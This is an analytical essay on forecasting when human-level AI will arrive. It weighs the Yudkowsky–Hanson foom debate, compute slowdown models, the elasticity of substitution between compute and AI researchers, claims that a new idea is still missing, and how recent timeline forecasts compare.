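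*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews what Yudkowsky and Hanson predicted about "foom", their word for a sudden rise in AI capability. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996. He thought that about ten important insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, or possibly only one or two. Hanson wrote that successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones.

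According to the review, Hanson did clearly better than Yudkowsky on compute. Someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been very surprised by AlexNet and the growth in training compute that followed. Yudkowsky has since said that recent results depended on huge amounts of compute because of researchers' limitations, not because intelligence requires it. That may be true, and it is consistent with his view of what is possible, but it would mean that his forecast of what people would do was wrong.

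His supporters can reply that researchers in 2008 lacked the transformer as well as the chips, and might have made rapid progress if they had known its design. A rough calculation partly supports this. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full efficiency, it could have trained GPT-2 in about 12 days, so knowing the design would have helped a great deal. But GPT-3 would have taken nearly ten years, and GPT-4 more than 600 years.

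Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on some predictions and worse on others. He considered Lenat's Cyc project promising, while Yudkowsky dismissed it almost completely and was right. Hanson also thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely than human-designed AI to arrive first, but such copies seem no closer now than they were then. But he expected AI designs to become more alike and improvements to spread between projects, as happened with the transformer. According to the review, he came out a little ahead overall, though the result depends on how much weight each prediction gets.

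Readers of the review still disagree about several of these verdicts. One reader compares the debate to astrology, arguing that a proper forecast should leave little to argue about once its time has passed. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about 700 pages with few dates or quantities, so a critic has to decide what they predicted before scoring it. Because Cotra published her numbers, others could find a mistake in them, measure it and calculate how far it had moved her forecast date.

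## What the disagreement implies for forecasts made now

Cotra's forecast assumed that compute and methods would both keep improving at rates she specified. Bengio and colleagues are less sure, and consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. A forecaster's choice among these outcomes depends largely on whether they think compute or ideas determine the rate of progress.

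### If compute growth slows

The extreme formula of Cunningham and colleagues is capability = min(A, C) × C, where A is the efficiency of methods and C is compute. Under this formula, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them, so a slowdown in compute growth would hold back capability far more than under the usual formula, capability = A × C. Suppose compute stops growing at 100 units while researchers keep doubling the efficiency of their methods every year.

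| Year | A | A × C | min(A, C) × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

For two years nobody could tell the formulas apart. After that, capability keeps doubling under A × C and stops under the other formula.

Past growth does not show which formula is closer to the truth. If methods are always ahead of compute, the "min" formula gives a capability of C². An analyst who divides that by compute will report that methods are improving exactly as fast as compute grows. But all of that progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

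Cunningham and colleagues write that experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that A × C is wrong. The experiments do show that A × C fails as a general rule, because the transformer's benefit depends on scale. But most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, so the "min" formula is also too extreme.

A slowdown might also do less damage than the experiments imply. If researchers found large-scale methods because they expected large training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, a long shortage of compute might lead them to methods that get more out of small runs. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since the largest budgets have been growing quickly for more than a decade.

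*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the timing of the effect. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

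In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute and on methods that improve through experiments, which also need compute. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of methods eventually grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth through both smaller training runs and slower discovery. If compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so does the horizon, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

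They then used OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which the company's compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress towards it has to be made while compute is growing slowly.

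The evidence for the model is thin, as Whitfill and colleagues say. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. More recent METR data, which Tadepalli cites, show horizons doubling every four to seven months. If horizons have started growing faster without a matching change in compute, they are not simply proportional to it. The estimate of the delay is more useful than the dates.

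The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Money is one possible limit, since spending that starts at 1 per cent of a country's output and triples every year would exceed the entire output in just over four years. Local opposition is another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that Americans' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

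Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than research labour, limits the discovery of better methods. With this assumption they deliberately rule out any large gain from AI systems that do research, which could offset a slowdown.

### A million researchers sharing the same computers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the paper, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, a leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would all need the same chips to test their ideas.

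How much they would achieve depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might choose better experiments, or design smaller ones that answer the same question. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to salaries, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

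A common formula for research output, here with equal weight on both inputs, is

output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experimental compute and L is research labour. When σ is exactly 1, the output is √(KL). The table keeps K at 1 and adds researchers.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
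| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double output, but if it is 2, the extra researchers would transform the field.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

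The answer is very different if researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow 100-fold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

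Neither number deserves much confidence. The data cover only 27 company-years, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error of that size would not affect the estimates, because they depend only on how the ratio of compute to staff varied. But if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over the years, the estimates could be badly wrong, especially the −0.10, which depends on the assumption that the number of full-size experiments stayed the same.

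Chan and colleagues call the later evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. But small experiments are worst at detecting innovations whose benefits depend on scale, and these innovations may have produced most of the past gains.

Even if thinking can replace experiments, ideas may become harder to find. Economists describe this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of methods doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, better methods also mean more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of research produces more than enough new researchers for the next doubling, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9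 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it.

About half of Tadepalli's simulations produced such an acceleration. In the simulations, AI systems must take over a growing share of research tasks, and each unit of compute must do more research on the tasks they have taken over. The estimated returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, its return could easily be above or below 1.

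But in this model Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and leaves out the compute they need for experiments and for training their successors. The simulations are therefore weak evidence on whether compute would be the bottleneck. Someone who believes the elasticity is close to zero should put the chance of an acceleration on fixed compute much lower.

Cunningham and colleagues use a calculation that can draw on companies' reports. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, making methods about 15 per cent more efficient is worth one point. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. A model that scores one point higher must therefore increase research effort by about 15 per cent to produce the next point without other help. If it increases effort by more than that, progress accelerates.

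Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that the company's models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Anthropic's model of early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

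The threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year. With Ho's later guess of ten times a year and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed it. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would mean lower returns and a higher threshold, unless methods also started improving much faster.

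One METR experiment suggests that returns can fall quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people could still make further gains at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' result comes from a single run on one problem, so it may not describe AI research in general.

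The companies' other reports describe very rapid automation. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, and the share of research and development they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Yet in September it reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

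These reports are compatible. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks that must be done one after another, and AI systems take over 26 per cent of them from people and finish those instantly. The project then takes 74 per cent as long, so it goes 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI systems would have to do half of the tasks. If the remaining tasks include waiting for training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more, further automation may not help much.

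In 2025, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance.

### Whether an idea is missing

Some of the best-known researchers, including people who did much to popularize scaling, think that neither more compute nor faster refinement of current methods will be enough.

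Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. They score highly on hard tests but make basic mistakes in ordinary work, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He doubted that 100 times the scale would transform what models could do, but he expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years.

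Sutton had raised a more basic objection on the same podcast that September. He argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. They have no goal of their own by which to judge whether an action was right, he said, and they stop learning once they are in use. Supporters of language models often cite "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton thinks these models rely heavily on human knowledge because people wrote the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

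In September 2026, LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French publication Alliancy. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and to plan. He has a professional interest in this conclusion because he works on a different kind of neural network, and companies that sell language models have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

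The training methods behind reasoning models partly address Sutton's criticism, because the models learn from their own successes and failures, which is a form of experience. Chan and colleagues point out that this works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. A model can test a change to a training program in minutes, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. The methods also don't address Sutton's complaint that learning stops when people start using the model.

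Alexander replies differently in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs an idea as big as the transformer or even deep learning, but says it could still arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years. He gives the idea a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years.

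The numbers follow from a simple version of the rule, in which the chance of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t). With T = 9, there is a 25 per cent chance that the wait is under three years and a 25 per cent chance that it is over 27 years. For an idea as big as deep learning, the upper figure is 48 years. Alexander stresses the early part of the range because he is answering people who dismiss early dates, but the late part is just as likely.

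The rule is also a weak guide. Alexander's own list of discoveries has a gap between networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The rule would have given about a 2 per cent chance in 1968 of so long a wait, and about a 2 per cent chance in 2009 that the next advance would come within a year. Those are the most awkward years for the rule, but they show how poorly the time since the last discovery predicts the wait for the next one. Alexander expects the large increase in the number of researchers to shorten the wait.

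He also argues that a new idea would take effect quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the computers. If language models stopped improving, he expects companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then resume scaling where they left off. OpenAI's first reasoning models provide some support, since they combined old ideas and immediately raised the best scores. But the next idea may not suit present chips, or may need data about the physical world that nobody has collected. His estimate of a few months is a guess, and researchers looking for a way forward in the 1990s needed much longer.

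Cheap compute at least makes the search easier. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about whether one new idea could lead suddenly to very powerful AI, estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a brain performs in a lifetime, now costs about $200,000 and will cost $30,000 in five years. Many more people will be able to test a new kind of learning at that scale. The commenter does not think this alone justifies more than a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years, but thinks a new method could also build on language models.

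The AI companies mostly expect to get much further with their current methods. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If an idea is missing, such a system might find it. But Cunningham and colleagues think automated researchers may be good at improvements they can measure on a benchmark and much worse at the major breakthroughs that people like Sutskever say are needed.

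### From these answers to a date

Current forecasts can look further apart than they are, because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | 2027 | AI systems take over AI research |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
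| Whitfill and colleagues | AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time | 2029 or 2033 | Compute growth continues or slows |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The 2027 date from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, is part of a detailed story about how AI might develop, not a survey result or a median. The group has since revised its estimates. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, so anyone who thinks experiments would be the bottleneck should expect a later date.

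The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is conditional. It is the experts' median date if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Half of 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the experts are somewhat more sceptical than the date suggests. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The institute's superforecasters gave 2047 under the same condition.

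The definition also makes the forecast date later, since it requires AI to do better than nearly all professionals in every such occupation. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the work. AI could automate most of its own development by 2028 and still do worse than a good teacher or manager for years afterward, so Clark and the institute's experts could both be right.

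The formula from the previous section shows how much the remaining disagreements matter. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI requires a million times today's effective compute, that compute grows fourfold a year, and that methods become three times as efficient each year.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 12 times | 5.6 |
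| Compute growth halves on a log scale, and methods slow in proportion | 3.5 times | 11 |
| Compute stops growing, but methods keep improving | 3 times | 13 |
| Compute stops growing, and better methods no longer help without it | None | No end |
| Compute growth continues, and AI researchers double the pace of improvement in methods | 36 times | 3.9 |
| Both trends continue, but a necessary idea takes nine years to find | 12 times | 9 |

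Doubling the pace of research saves less than two years here, because compute is already growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, doubling the pace would save more time. Methods would become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times, and the wait would fall from about 13 years to just over six. This assumes that AI researchers could work at the faster pace without extra experiments.

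A missing idea delays the date only if people find it after the compute is available. If somebody finds it in three years, the wait is still 5.6 years, and a forecast that ignored the problem would get the date right. If it takes 27 years, which is as likely as three under Alexander's rule, the extrapolation would be more than 20 years too early.
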